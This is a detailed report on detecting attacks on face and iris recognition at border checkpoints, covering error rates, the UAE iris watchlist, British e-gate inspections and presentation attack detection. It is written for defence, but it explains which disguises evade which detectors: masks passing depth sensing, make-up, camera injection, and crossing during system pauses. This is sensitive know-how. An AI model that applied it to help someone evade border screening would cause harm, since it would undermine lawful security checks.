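# Detecting adversarial attacks on face and iris recognition at government checkpoints

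## How a biometric checkpoint decides and where it can be deceived

Biometric recognition is the automated comparison of bodily features. Governments use it at borders and other checkpoints to determine whether a traveller is the person named in a document or appears on a list of people to stop. Face recognition uses ordinary photographs, and every electronic passport stores one in its chip. Iris recognition uses the pattern in the coloured ring around the pupil, which a camera records in near-infrared light. Both can be used for verification, which compares a traveller with one stored record (1:1), or for a watchlist search, which compares the traveller with every record in a database (1:N).

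An adversarial attack on a biometric checkpoint is a deliberate attempt to make it give a wrong answer. Attackers wear disguises, present printed pictures, doctor passport photographs or tamper with the equipment. Detection means finding signs of the attempt in the checkpoint's images, scores and logs, preferably while the traveller is still in the building. The signs depend on how the system reaches its answer.

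### A face at an e-gate

A traveller at an e-gate, an automated barrier that opens if all its checks pass, lays her passport on the reader. The gate copies the photograph from the chip and checks the issuing state's digital signature to confirm that nobody has altered the data since issue. This check cannot show whether the photograph was genuine when the passport office accepted it.

A camera then takes several pictures of her. Software locates the face, and a quality check rejects frames that are blurred, badly lit or turned too far from the lens. Presentation attack detection (PAD), which not every checkpoint has, runs alongside the quality check. This hardware or software decides whether a genuine, undisguised person is in front of the camera.

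Next comes the template, the compact form in which the system compares faces. A neural network trained on photographs of a great many people converts each face image into a list of numbers, commonly 512 of them. Such a list is a vector, and one can picture it as an arrow in a space of 512 dimensions. Training adjusts the network until arrows from the same person point in nearly the same direction and arrows from different people point apart. The comparison score is therefore usually the cosine of the angle between two arrows *a* and *b*:

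cos θ = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

In two dimensions, the vectors (3, 4) and (4, 3) have a cosine similarity of 24/25, or 0.96, which is an angle of about 16 degrees, while (3, 4) and (−4, 3) have a similarity of 0, which is a right angle. Templates of unrelated people tend to be near a right angle to each other. Templates from two photographs of the same person are closer together, though differences in age, pose and lighting widen the angle between them. No single number in a template represents the width of a nose or the distance between the eyes, so an officer cannot tell from a high score what produced it.

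The gate declares a match if the score clears the threshold. Passenger Terminal Today's *CBP and Philadelphia International upgrade passenger processing for US nationals* describes a similar sequence, in which U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) compares a live picture with photographs it already holds, runs law enforcement vetting and creates a crossing record. A traveller who fails a check goes to secondary inspection, where an officer checks them more fully.

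### An iris against a watchlist

The United Arab Emirates built the best documented watchlist of irises. Name searches could not find expelled foreigners who came back under new names, sometimes within a day and often on genuine passports that their home countries had issued with the changed details. *Iris recognition and the challenge of homeland and border control security* (Al-Raisi and Al-Khouri, 2008) describes how the Abu Dhabi police, who employed both authors, began to record people's irises at expulsion and to compare arriving passengers' irises with those records.

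A passenger looks at the camera for a second or two. *Iris recognition border-crossing system in the UAE* (Daugman and Malhas, 2004), written by the algorithm's inventor and the head of the company that supplied the network, describes the technical steps that follow. Software finds the inner and outer edges of the iris and the eyelids, then maps the iris onto coordinates that do not depend on the eye's distance from the camera or, within limits, on the size of the pupil. Filters called wavelets measure the texture at each spot and assign it one of four states, recorded as two bits. The result is a 512-byte string of ones and zeros called the IrisCode.

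The computer compares two codes by calculating the fraction of bits that differ, called the Hamming distance. The strings 10110010 and 10010110 differ in two of eight places, so their distance is 0.25. A smaller distance means a closer likeness, so the system declares a match when the distance falls below the threshold, the reverse of the rule for face scores.

Iris codes from different eyes disagree in about half their bits, as two series of coin tosses would. Neighbouring bits are not independent, so Daugman and Malhas estimate that a code is equivalent to only about 250 independent tosses. Even so, it is extremely rare for the fraction of disagreeing bits to fall far from one half by chance, and they found none below 0.290 in 204 million comparisons of different eyes. Two images of the same eye differ much less, although eyelids, reflections and poor focus always add some disagreement.

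If the search finds a match, an officer takes the passenger to another station and pulls up the expulsion record with its photograph. Otherwise, the passenger continues to the ordinary passport check.

### Four error rates

The false match rate is the share of comparisons between different people that the system wrongly accepts, and the false non-match rate is the share of comparisons of the same person that it wrongly rejects. Raising the threshold lowers the false match rate and raises the false non-match rate. In an invented test of 1,000 different-person and 1,000 same-person face comparisons, a system with a threshold of 0.30 might wrongly accept 20 of the different-person pairs and wrongly reject 5 of the same-person pairs, which gives a false match rate of 2% and a false non-match rate of 0.5%. With the same camera and algorithm but a threshold of 0.40, the counts might become 1 and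 30, or 0.1% and 3%.

PAD makes two kinds of error. The missed-attack rate (APCER) is the share of attack presentations of one species that PAD accepts as genuine. A species is one type of object or disguise, such as a printed photograph or a patterned contact lens. The false-alarm rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine presentations that PAD flags as attacks. These rates also trade off against each other. If an agency makes its PAD stricter and the false-alarm rate rises from 0.5% to 2%, a checkpoint with 10,000 honest travellers a day sends 200 of them to secondary inspection instead of 50.

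Testers normally measure the false match rate by comparing people who made no effort to resemble each other, so a low rate does not show that a checkpoint can resist attack. The recognition software in an e-gate with a false match rate of one in a million might still match a good mask to the passport holder nearly every time, because the mask resembles the holder. Stopping the mask depends on PAD having a low missed-attack rate for that type of mask. If PAD missed 10% of such masks and 80% of the missed masks matched the holder, 8% of attempts would succeed.

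### The threshold in the Emirates

A watchlist search multiplies the opportunities for a false match, and the Emirates system shows by how much. Al-Raisi and Al-Khouri gave an average of 7,405 searches a day against 840,751 records:

7,405 × 840,751 = 6,225,761,155 comparisons a day

Daugman measured the false match rates at different thresholds by comparing 632,500 of the Emirates' IrisCodes with one another, about 200 billion pairs. An operator can estimate the number of false matches per day by multiplying the rate at the chosen threshold by the number of daily comparisons.

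| Hamming threshold | False match rate | Expected false matches |
|---|---|---|
| 0.317 | 1 in 1 million | about 6,200 a day |
| 0.302 | 1 in 8 million | about 780 a day |
| 0.282 | 1 in 284 million | about 22 a day |
| 0.272 | 1 in 13 billion | about one every two days |
| 0.262 | 1 in 200 billion | about one a month |

A false match rate of one in a million would be useless for searching this database, since about 57% of searches would return at least one innocent stranger's record. The same rate would work very well for verification. If all 7,405 travellers a day each presented a randomly chosen stranger's record, the system would wrongly accept one about every 135 days.

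The right threshold also depends on the size of the database. The Emirates added about 700 records a day, enough to enlarge the database by 30% in a year. With a fixed threshold and constant traffic, false matches would increase in proportion. Daugman and Malhas reported that the system therefore adjusted its threshold automatically to the size of the database.

The rate in the bottom row of the table is estimated from a single false match among 200 billion comparisons, so it could easily be several times too low or too high. Al-Raisi and Al-Khouri themselves pointed out that the inventor had run the study and that others should check it.

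Tightening the threshold from 0.317 to 0.262 must also cause the system to miss more returning expellees, and nobody knows how many. The vendor claimed a false non-match rate of no more than 0.01%. By Daugman and Malhas's account, a British government test in 2001 had found a rate of 0.2% after three attempts, twenty times as high. The system had caught 56,484 people by the time Al-Raisi and Al-Khouri wrote. It would have missed about 6 others at the vendor's rate, about 113 at the British rate, and about 570 at a rate of 1%. The list of people caught would look the same in all three cases, and, as Al-Raisi and Al-Khouri observed, an expellee whom the system fails to recognise is happy about it and does not report the error.

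They were reassured because the system checks both eyes, and they calculated the chance of missing both as one in a million. Their own figures give one in 100 million (0.01% of 0.01%). But multiplying the two rates assumes that the eyes fail independently. That is reasonable for a stray reflection, but wrong when someone is deliberately trying to avoid a match, as the expellees who put in eye drops before the check were.

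### Impostors and concealers

Those expellees were concealers, attackers who want to avoid being recognised. Impostors want the system to recognise them as somebody else. The type of attacker a checkpoint attracts depends mainly on whether a match lets people through. Verification at an e-gate attracts impostors because a match opens the barrier, while a watchlist attracts concealers because a match stops the traveller.

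After September 2018, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) caught more than 270 impostors using other people's genuine travel documents, according to an undated account published by AFCEA, a US association for defence and government electronics. CBP had by then processed more than 50 million travellers with face recognition, so it caught roughly one impostor for every 185,000 travellers. The United Arab Emirates caught one person for every 115 searches, but it searched only selected groups, chiefly first-time holders of work visas and visitors from certain countries. Neither figure includes attackers who got through.

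Concealment is easier than impersonation, because an impostor has to bring his template close to one particular record, while a concealer only has to move hers away from her own, in almost any direction. Blur, bad light, a half-closed eye and a strict match threshold all make impersonation harder and concealment easier. A quality check that looks like a convenience at an e-gate is therefore a security control in watchlist screening, where an agency that accepts a poor image has in effect recorded a "no match".

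The number of records searched does not always show which kind of attacker to expect. According to a notice in the Federal Register, CBP uses a flight's passenger manifest to gather photographs from passports, visas and earlier inspections, then compares each face at the departure gate with this small gallery. Although the system makes many comparisons, the traveller wants a match, so the attacker to expect is an impostor. Each photograph in the gallery gives him another chance to match. With 300 photographs and a false match rate of one in 100,000 per comparison, a stranger who made no effort to deceive the system would match somebody about 0.3% of the time.

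A wanted person travelling on someone else's passport must match the passport photograph without matching their own watchlist record. If the agency runs both checks on the same live image, deceiving them is considerably harder than deceiving either one alone.

### Where an attack enters

An attacker can interfere at five places between the original enrolment and the final decision, and each leaves evidence of a different sort.

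| Point of entry | What the attacker changes | Where evidence may remain |
|---|---|---|
| Enrolment photograph | The reference picture, for example by submitting a morph, a blend of two or more faces that each person can match | The stored picture, and its differences from a trusted live one |
| Space before the camera | The face or eye on show, with an object, a disguise or an altered feature (a presentation attack) | Texture, depth, reflections and movement in the captured frames |
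| Link behind the camera | The image on its way to the server (an injection attack), or the answer on its way back | Device data, irregularities in the video stream, logs that disagree |
| Software | The recognition model, the threshold or the PAD settings | Differences from the approved version, shifts in the usual scores |
| Database | The records, or the range of records that a search covers | Audit trails, record counts that do not add up |

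Adversarial perturbations are changes computed to make a recognition model give a wrong answer. They have no separate row in the table. An attacker can introduce them on a worn object, in an enrolment photograph or through an injected image. The attack exploits what the model learned in training and leaves the software unchanged.

The data link behind the camera has grown longer. Biometric Update's *CBP biometric expansion at US borders moves ahead with new Global Entry* reported that, in CBP's plans for capture on the move, the checkpoint sends each image with accompanying data to a central service, which returns a result to the device. Both messages need protection. The risk is greater when the capture device is an ordinary phone. In *Projekt Horizon Europe OnMoveID*, Vovk, Lajić and colleagues (2026) describe a European research project for border checks by smartphone. They treat the phone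 as untrusted because software that imitates a camera can bypass the lens and feed a false video to the application. They plan to detect injection and presentation attacks in separate layers, because even a perfect test for masks does not help when nobody is in front of the phone.

Databases are exposed in more ordinary ways. The Emirates enrolled irises at about 20 centres and copied the data to a central database every two minutes, and the central site could remotely change which records a border workstation searched. Al-Raisi and Al-Khouri described encryption for the stored iris codes and transmissions, and an audit trail for changes and searches. Encryption keeps outsiders from reading or altering the codes, but detecting misuse by an insider authorised to change search ranges depends on someone reviewing the audit trail.

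### Checkpoints in 2026

These systems now handle a large part of the world's border traffic. In the United States, a final rule of October 2025 allows the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) to photograph all noncitizens on entry and exit (Immigration Policy Tracking Project, 2025, *CBP issues final rule to collect biometric information from noncitizens*). By October 2026, US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had checked a billion travellers by face and was using the technology for entry at every US airport with international arrivals and for exit at 66 airports (McConvey, 2026, *CBP face biometrics reach 1B travelers checked in 25 years since 9/11*).

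The newest American systems no longer require travellers to stop in front of a camera. Cudahy (2026), in *Global Entry trials new camera capture tech at 6 major airports*, described arriving in San Francisco and hearing an officer call his name and clear him before he had noticed any camera. Global Entry is CBP's programme for pre-vetted travellers, and the trial cameras photograph them as they walk towards the officer. Kimery (2026), in *CBP seeks walk-through biometric facial comparison at 38 airport terminals*, reported that by September CBP was seeking walk-through capture at 38 terminals.

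Outdoor capture is harder. In spring 2026 DHS tested three systems on pedestrians leaving the country over the Progreso bridge in Texas, by day and after dark, with cameras on poles at several heights. *DHS Tests Facial Biometrics for Pedestrian Border Exit* (Edwards, 2026) lists hats, sunglasses, umbrellas and walking pace among the things the software had to handle, and quotes a CBP director who said that image capture had exceeded expectations. That is real progress, since a CBP field test published internally in 2016 had found face and iris matching of pedestrians unsatisfactory. In a 2022 DHS trial with 575 volunteers, only 17 of 40 pairings of camera and algorithm reached the target for correct identification, as Defense Daily reported. But all of these results concern people who were not trying to deceive the system, so an improvement in them does not mean that a system has become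 better at detecting masks.

The EU's Entry/Exit System (EES) replaces passport stamps for non-EU nationals on short stays with a digital record that includes fingerprints and a facial photograph. The European Commission's *A more secure, efficient and convenient way of travelling for non-EU nationals* (2026) declared it fully operational on 10 April 2026. By late September it had registered 210 million entries, and 70,000 people had been refused entry, according to Oslobođenje's *Evropski EES sistem registrovao 210 miliona ulaza u EU, odbijeno 70.000 osoba* (2026). These totals do not show how many refusals, if any, followed a detected disguise or false photograph.

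They also don't show the hours when nobody was collecting biometrics. In *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints*, Macdonald (2026) reported in August that border authorities had to switch the system off when passenger numbers overwhelmed it. The automatic permission to pause checks expired on 6 September, although Pasola, in *Entry/Exit System update*, noted that some flexibility might continue and that the public cannot find out which airports are suspending checks at a given time. A week later, Liang (2026), in *EU lets 9 Schengen countries delay full EES biometric checks*, reported that officials had informally allowed nine countries to delay full implementation indefinitely. A pause is worse for detection than a poor camera, because an attacker who crosses during a pause needs no disguise and leaves no picture to examine afterwards.

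Walk-through capture produces less useful images than an e-gate does. An e-gate's designers know the distance and the lighting, so they can look for fine skin texture or for the way a surface reflects a known lamp. A moving face at several metres yields fewer pixels and more blur, under light that changes with the weather, and the details that distinguish skin from paper or silicone are among the first to be lost. Ordinary clothing and accessories also interfere. An e-gate can stay closed until a traveller removes her sunglasses, but on a bridge in Texas half the honest pedestrians may be wearing them, and a PAD system that treated sunglasses as suspicious would overwhelm officers with false alarms.

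Motion can also help a checkpoint recognise a face and detect a fake. Vovk and colleagues plan to use video, collecting the clearest view of the eyes, nose and mouth over many frames. A shift in viewpoint exposes a flat photograph because its parts do not move relative to each other as those of a solid head do, and slight changes in skin colour can reveal a pulse. These cues require multiple frames, so a checkpoint that keeps only the sharpest image for matching loses them.

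## Why operators miss attacks and what they must know about their own system

A successful attack on a biometric checkpoint looks like normal operation. An impostor whom the e-gate accepts gets a green light and walks through like any honest traveller. A concealer whom the watchlist search fails to recognise triggers no alert, just like an innocent passenger. Neither complains. Complaints come from honest people whom the gate rejected, and staff mostly report faults such as jammed doors and frozen screens. An agency that judges its system by complaints and alarms will therefore report near-perfect performance whether its security is good or bad.

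The usual statistics, such as the referral rate, hardly help operators notice missed attacks. Neal (2022) reported in *An inspection of ePassport gates* that more than 58 million travellers used Britain's e-gates in 2019 and that the Home Office, the interior ministry, seemed to aim for a referral rate below 8%. Suppose one traveller in 100,000, or 580 a year, carried somebody else's passport. Gates that stopped 97% of them would let 17 through, and gates that stopped 70% would let 174 through. With either set of gates, a referral rate of about 8% would send officers some 4.6 million travellers. The worse gates would refer 157 fewer people, a drop of 0.003%, which would be too small to distinguish from ordinary weekly variation.

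Al-Raisi and Al-Khouri recalled that when bad lighting stopped the cameras of the Emirates' iris watchlist from capturing an iris, staff rang the help desk to say that the system was not working. Staff did not call when the system missed someone who had been expelled, and the police could discover the miss only from immigration records, if the traveller had kept the same name. Such a cross-check is worth having, but it mostly finds the people who made the least effort to hide their identity.

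Some missed attacks surface later, through an arrest inland or a tip-off. An agency can look for others by sending in testers or re-examining stored scores, but complaints and alarms won't reveal them. Outside inspectors can find out how much agencies depend on complaints and alarms anyway, and in Britain they have checked twice.

### Two inspections of the British e-gates

The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration (ICIBI) examines the Home Office's work at the border. In August 2020 there were 268 ePassport gates at British airports and at the rail terminals in Paris and Brussels. The first inspection of the gates ran from June 2020 to January 2021, and David Neal, who became chief inspector in March 2021, reported its findings. The pandemic kept inspectors out of the airports apart from a brief visit to Heathrow, so the findings rest on documents and interviews. For the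 second inspection, described in *A re-inspection of ePassport gates* (Neal, 2024), inspectors spent one day at each of Heathrow, Luton and Stansted in May 2023, watching the staff of Border Force, the Home Office's border agency.

In 2020 the inspectors asked for the contracts with Vision-Box, the Portuguese company that supplied the gates. The Home Office sent a link to a public version that omitted the prices and performance targets. Officials said the gates had to be available 98% of the time and Vision-Box had to repair a failed bank of gates within two hours. Both targets concern uptime, so a gate that let everyone through could still meet them. Commercial staff also admitted that the Home Office had at one stage measured Vision-Box against the targets in another supplier's contract.

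The fault statistics had a similar gap. From October to December 2019 the Home Office counted 1,084 failures that put some or all of the gates at an installation out of action. It recorded nothing in a further category, for gates that still worked but had "issues". A gate whose doors still opened after its PAD had stopped working would presumably belong in that category.

Guidance told officers to log malfunctions, tailgaters and unexpected rejections. Inspectors asked for the logs of five airports or terminals and received an incomplete set, some of it handwritten. The logs recorded few outcomes and had no categories for finding patterns. One officer said the gates were down about 30% of the time, while the central figures regularly showed availability above 99%. Officers may remember the bad days best, but some faults may also be missing from the central figures, since the IT department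 said staff saved faults up and reported them in batches.

The Home Office kept better records of control breaches, its term for passengers whom a gate lets through by mistake. It listed 60 since 2018, and Neal accepted that they were very rare, but the list can include only the mistakes that somebody noticed. One officer said that a traveller might occasionally get through on a relative's passport when a family travelled together, and that staff would stop the person if they spotted it. In biometric terms, the gate has then accepted an impostor, and officers would find an impostor travelling alone much harder to spot.

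During the pandemic, officers told inspectors that passengers were getting through the gates in face masks, and some suspected that somebody had lowered the match threshold. The Home Office replied that it had not changed the threshold since 2013. Its digital passenger team said that every recorded case had involved the genuine passport holder, and took this as evidence that the algorithm was working. A steep rise in rejections gave this view some support, since it suggests that many masked passengers failed. But the recorded cases were the ones that staff had caught, and Neal wondered how many others nobody had detected or recorded.

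Showing that these passengers were genuine also doesn't explain why the gates accepted half-covered faces when they were supposed to check for attempts to trick the camera. This is more worrying, because a check that accepts a surgical mask may accept other coverings too.

Officers were meant to make up for some of these weaknesses. A monitoring officer watches up to ten gates on a screen, looking for tailgaters and watchlist matches. Border Force recommended doing this for no more than 30 minutes at a time and set a limit of one hour, broadly in line with advice from Frontex, the EU's border agency. During the first inspection, officers described stints of three or four hours. The Home Office agreed to enforce the limit, reissued the instructions and marked the matter as closed. In May 2023, officers at all three airports were still exceeding the limit. One at Luton had been watching for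 almost two hours, and officers at Stansted said their rostered stints averaged 90 minutes.

Neal's most important finding for detecting attacks was that local managers now received little more than the total number of referrals. Until 2021 they had also received a breakdown of why the gates had turned people away, including the number who had failed the face check. They lost this breakdown when the Home Office moved the gates to Border Crossing, a new watchlist system.

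A steady overall referral rate can hide a large drop in face-match failures. Suppose that gates refer 8% of travellers, 3% because the face did not match and 5% for other reasons. If somebody loosens the match threshold and face failures fall to 1%, while out-of-date immigration records push other referrals up to 7%, the total is still 8%. This is plausible, because old records of residence applications were producing a large share of the referrals at Luton and Stansted. Those records may also explain why inspectors never saw anyone use the face-matching equipment that Border Force provides for catching impostors at the referral desks.

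Neither inspection showed that impostors were getting through or measured how often they did. Neal made 21 recommendations, about training, radios, rosters and records among other things, but did not ask for a false match rate or a missed-attack rate. If successful attacks had doubled, inspectors probably could not have told from the records they saw.

### The Home Office's replies and later events

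The Home Office's *Response to the ICIBI's report on ePassport gates* (2022) accepted seven of the first 15 recommendations fully and seven in part. The department considered the fault reporting problem solved because it had introduced a single reporting method in March 2021. It also described complaints about the gates as low, but admitted that its systems could not report on them in the detail inspectors had asked for, so the low count is weak evidence even of passenger satisfaction.

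After the second inspection, the Home Office (2024) promised to sort out the rosters by 31 March 2024 and said local teams could now see data for every gate. It mentioned transaction counts and "more detailed data breakdowns", but did not say whether these included the reasons for referral, which a manager needs in order to see a drop in failed face checks.

The government dismissed Neal from the inspectorate in February 2024 over comments to the press about border security, and his post stood empty for about three months. His successor, David Bolt, welcomed the department's renewed effort to track whether it carried out the recommendations it had accepted, according to Civil Service World's *Immigration watchdog urges Home Office to address continued delays to inspection reports*. Publication remained slow, and in March 2026 a parliamentary committee protested that three inspection reports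 from the previous year were still unpublished, according to EIN's *Home Affairs Committee “extremely concerned” over Home Office delay* (2026).

The gates have also changed. The government announced in *More children eligible for egates in boost for families this summer* (2026) that children aged eight and nine could use more than 290 gates from July. Euronews' *What travellers need to know about the UK's new contactless e-gates* (2026) reported that in October airports began introducing contactless gates, which let eligible travellers through without showing a passport. *Amadeus confirmed as supplier for UK contactless biometric border gates* (Burt, 2026) reported that the technology was live at East Midlands Airport and would spread across the country by early 2027.

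A gate that does not read a passport must get its reference photograph from another source and may have to search a gallery for it. Any error rates measured on the old gates will not apply to the new ones. There may also be fewer officers to notice anything odd. In ICIBI's *Inspection report published* (2026), the chief inspector, John Tuckett, listed workforce reductions among the aims of the digital border and called for clearer responsibility for delivering its benefits. The Home Office accepted all three of his recommendations.

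### Four gaps in an operator's knowledge

An operator may not know what its threshold means, which attacks its presentation attack detection (PAD) can detect, what an update changed, or what it can learn from its own records. Each of these gaps needs a different remedy.

A threshold means little without the error rates at that setting. The Home Office knew that its setting dated from 2013, but it gave inspectors no document stating the false match rate or false non-match rate at that setting. Neal's account of a document about the replacement algorithm gives the false match rate as both around 0.01% and one in 100,000, but 0.01% is one in 10,000. It is unclear who made the error, but it remained after the Home Office checked the report for factual accuracy.

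Inspectors also had trouble finding out who controlled the threshold. Different officials named ministers, the digital passenger team and "a number of governance structures". The Home Office eventually explained that changing it required a submission to ministers, after which another company, Fujitsu, would make the change with a configuration tool. The procedure is sound as described, but an operator also needs a log showing that nobody has used the tool without permission.

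Error rates can change over the years even if the threshold stays the same, because the people using the gates change. Since 2013 Britain has opened its gates to more nationalities and to younger children, and a senior manager told inspectors that older algorithms were based on European data sets with less ethnic diversity. A model that performs badly on a group may reject too many of its members, accept too many impostors among them, or both. The agency will hear about the rejections but may not learn of the impostors.

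The second gap concerns PAD. A supplier may truthfully claim that its product detects 93% of attacks even if it misses most masks. In a test with 900 printed photographs and 100 silicone masks, for example, PAD might miss 9 photographs and 60 masks. The pooled missed-attack rate would be 6.9%, but the rate would be 1% for photographs and 60% for masks. An attacker can choose to use a mask, so the operator needs the result for each species, as well as the camera, software version and settings that the testers used. A certificate covers only the attacks that were tested, and Neal's chapter on measuring effectiveness gives no missed-attack rate for the British gates.

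Updates can make what an operator has learned about the system out of date. Scores from two recognition models are not on the same scale, even if both run from 0 to 1. An old model might give one pair of strangers in 100,000 a score above 0.40, and its replacement one pair in 2,000, yet the settings screen would show the same threshold of 0.40 before and after the update. An operator can catch this by running both models on the same stored pairs of photographs before switching.

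A more accurate algorithm can also remove an unplanned safeguard. Home Office staff argued that their ageing algorithm protected the border during the pandemic because it rejected so many masked faces. They expected newer algorithms to be accurate enough to match a traveller from the eye area alone. An upgrade could therefore let through covered faces that the old algorithm would have sent to an officer, and the agency would need a separate check for coverings.

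The British upgrade combined a new operating system, a new face algorithm and the connection to Border Crossing. Vision-Box complained that nobody was responsible for making sure the parts worked together. The digital passenger team thought the technology directorate should do it, the directorate disagreed with Vision-Box's view, and commercial staff believed the digital passenger team was already doing it. Each party can then test its own component and find nothing wrong, even though the system as a whole has lost something, such as the referral breakdown.

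Dependence on the supplier makes this harder to fix. Vision-Box supplied both the face algorithm and the monthly reports on gate performance, whose data could be five weeks old. Home Office technical staff wanted the upgrade to include real-time reporting, but this was not in the agreed scope. An agency in this position learns about a product mainly from the company that sells it. It can reduce this dependence through a contract that gives it a right to raw scores, advance notice of every model change and permission to run its own attack tests.

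The last gap is in the records. When a gate rejected a traveller, Border Crossing gave the officer at the referral desk a code explaining why, but managers could not get the codes in a form they could analyse for trends.

Records matter most when an attack is discovered late. Suppose police arrest a man in March who entered on a borrowed passport in January. To find out how he got through, investigators need the live image, the reference photograph, the comparison score, the PAD result, and the software version and threshold in use that day. If the agency kept only the outcome, they will learn only that the gate opened. Keeping face images reduces privacy, so the agency should choose a retention period with such investigations in mind and be able to justify it.

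It also has to record what officers conclude about the people the gates refer to them. Otherwise, a caught impostor and an honest traveller with a bad photograph look the same in the data, and nobody can calculate how many alarms were genuine. Britain has struggled with this too. ICIBI's *An inspection of refusals and cancellations of permission to enter the UK* notes that earlier inspections had already raised concerns about the quality of record keeping on refusals at the border.

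### The operator's inventory

The person in charge of a checkpoint should be able to fill in the table below, with a date and a supporting document for every answer. Each checkpoint needs its own table because lighting, camera angles and staffing differ between sites, even under the same contract. "Unknown" is an acceptable first answer if someone is assigned to find the real one.

| What the operator should know | What can pass unseen if the answer is missing |
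|---|---|
| Version of the matching, PAD and quality-check software, and what the last update changed | An attack that the previous version stopped, such as a covered face; tampering, because nobody can compare the software with an approved copy |
| Match threshold, who may change it, and the log of changes | A lookalike impostor after somebody loosens an e-gate's threshold; a concealer after somebody tightens a watchlist's |
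| False match and false non-match rates, measured on the checkpoint's own travellers and cameras | An impostor from a group in which the model confuses people; a concealer who benefits from the site's poor images |
| Attack species tested, with the missed-attack rate for each | Any species outside the test, such as a mask at a gate tested only with photographs |
| What happens when a check fails or somebody switches it off, and who receives the alert | Any attack during the outage, including one by a person with no disguise |
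| What the system stores, for how long, and who can search it | Repeat attacks by someone who has succeeded once; a method that the agency could have recognised from earlier cases |

Suppliers rarely discuss failed checks in their brochures. A check can fail closed, which stops everyone, or fail open, which lets people through without it. At Stansted, inspectors saw a gate's exit doors stick open. A monitoring officer left the screen, against guidance, and intercepted the passenger in time. Software can fail open less visibly, for instance if a gate treats no response from the PAD program as a pass.

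Watchlists can also become unavailable. Neal cited a National Audit Office figure showing that an early version of Border Crossing was available on only 54% of the days it was in live operation before the Home Office suspended it in 2020. The operator needs a written rule on whether the gates close when the watchlist is unavailable, and a list of the travellers who crossed during the outage so that staff can check them against the watchlist afterwards.

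E-gates mostly face impostors, so an e-gate operator who is missing several of these facts should usually start with the attack species. Watchlists mostly face people hiding their identity, so a watchlist operator in the same position should usually start with the false non-match rate on the site's own images. Either operator can find out this week who is able to change the threshold.

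## Detecting photographs, screens, masks and make-up at the face camera

Presentation attack detection (PAD) at a face camera has to work on objects that have little in common. A sheet of paper is flat, a phone screen emits light, and a silicone mask is three-dimensional and only reflects light. Each attack species changes the light reaching the lens differently, so a detector that picks up one of these changes can miss another completely.

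### What each species leaves behind

A printed photograph takes the least effort of these attacks. An impostor can hold up a picture of the passport holder, but a print is of little use to someone hiding from a watchlist, who would have to carry it past the camera in full view. A print is flat, doesn't blink, has no pulse and scatters light differently from skin. The camera may also capture the edge of the sheet and the fingers holding it.

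An impostor can also replay a video on a screen, where the face can blink and turn. But the screen is as flat as a print, and it gives off its own light, so its brightness does not follow the lamps in the gate. Its pixel grid can also interfere with the camera sensor's grid and produce broad bands known as moiré. If the camera samples the screen at 100 points per centimetre and the screen has 104 pixels per centimetre, the picture shows 104 − 100 = 4 bands per centimetre. The bands appear and disappear with changes in distance and focus, so a picture without them does not rule out a screen.

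A rigid mask is three-dimensional like a face, so it passes any test for flatness. An impostor needs a mask modelled on the passport holder, but someone trying to avoid recognition can use a mask of anybody else. The mask's cheeks and forehead stay still while the wearer talks, and it has edges around the eyes, mouth and neck.

Flexible masks, usually made of silicone, follow some of the wearer's movements and often cover the whole head, so fewer edges are visible. Detection then depends mainly on distinguishing the material from skin. Light entering living skin scatters beneath the surface and comes back reddened by blood, and the amount of reddening varies slightly with each heartbeat. Silicone hides this variation, and it can match skin under one lamp yet look quite different under another. The mask needs to resemble a specific person only if the wearer is impersonating someone rather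 than just hiding their own identity.

Heavy make-up mostly helps people who want to avoid being recognised, although it can also strengthen an impostor's existing likeness to someone else. It is especially hard for PAD to detect because the face is real, with warmth, depth, movement and a pulse. It shows up as a mismatch between colour and shape, such as shading that suggests a hollow where the cheek is flat. Pores may disappear, and the brows or lips may differ from those in the reference photograph. But many honest travellers wear heavy make-up, so an alarm for make-up alone would mostly flag them. Patterns computed to mislead the recognition model, for instance on glasses or stickers, are a separate problem.

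### How detectors read the traces

Texture analysis is the easiest method to add to an existing gate, because it works on an ordinary colour picture and can run on a remote server. Developers train a neural network on many images of genuine faces and of attacks. Its early layers respond to fine patterns such as printing dots, screen lines or missing pores, and its later layers combine these responses into one score. The system compares this score with a threshold. The network may do badly with attacks and cameras that were not in its training data. In *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation (FATE) Part 10*, a study for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Ngan, Grother and Hom (2023) tested 82 programs that work from the picture alone. The fastest typically took 17 milliseconds per image and the slowest 10.6 seconds.

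Depth sensing measures shape. With two cameras side by side, each point on a face appears at slightly different positions in the two pictures:

shift in pixels = f × B / Z

Here f is the focal length in pixels, B is the distance between the cameras and Z is the distance to the point. With a focal length of 1,000 pixels and cameras 6 cm apart, a nose 60 cm away shifts by 100 pixels and an ear 70 cm away by about 86. A tilted photograph can also produce a difference of 14 pixels, but its shift changes steadily from one side to the other, whereas a face's shift is largest in the middle. At 3 metres the difference between nose and ear shrinks to about 0.6 pixels, so this arrangement would work well inside an e-gate but poorly in a walk-through lane. It detects prints and screens, but a mask can pass because it is shaped like a face.

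Near-infrared cameras record light just beyond visible red. An ordinary screen emits hardly any of it, so a replayed face that looks bright to an officer appears dark in the image. Many prints lose contrast in near-infrared. Multispectral imaging compares pictures taken at several wavelengths. It is useful against masks because water in skin absorbs strongly at some longer infrared wavelengths, while dry materials and silicone reflect more. Sensors for those wavelengths are expensive.

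A thermal camera needs no lamp because it records the heat a body gives off. Prints and screens lack the pattern of warm and cool areas found on a living face. A mask blurs this pattern, but its contrast with skin fades as it warms up. A real face can also look unusual in a thermal image if the traveller is wearing spectacles, which block heat radiation, or has just come in from the cold.

Ordinary video can reveal a pulse if the recording is long enough. At 72 beats a minute, five seconds of video contain six beats, but two seconds of a traveller walking past contain only 2.4, which is very little for separating a heartbeat from flicker and movement. Vovk and colleagues, who are developing border checks by smartphone, plan to combine pulse detection with networks that analyse how a surface scatters light, and to use a depth sensor where the phone has one.

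In a challenge-and-response check, the system prompts the traveller to do something, such as blink or turn their head, and checks that the face reacts. A printed photograph fails, and so does a recorded video if the request is unpredictable, but someone in a mask can often do what is asked. Testers call these systems active, to distinguish them from passive systems, which require no action from the traveller. The six active systems in an early test by the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took between 22 and nearly 40 seconds, according to Biometric Update's *Idemia liveness detection tops DHS evaluation*.

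| Method | Time at a gate | Extra hardware | Honest travellers it may flag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texture analysis | From a fraction of a second to several seconds | None, apart from computing power | People in blurred pictures or unusual light |
| Depth sensing | Usually under a second | Depth sensor or second camera | People whose hair, glasses or head covering leaves gaps in the depth data |
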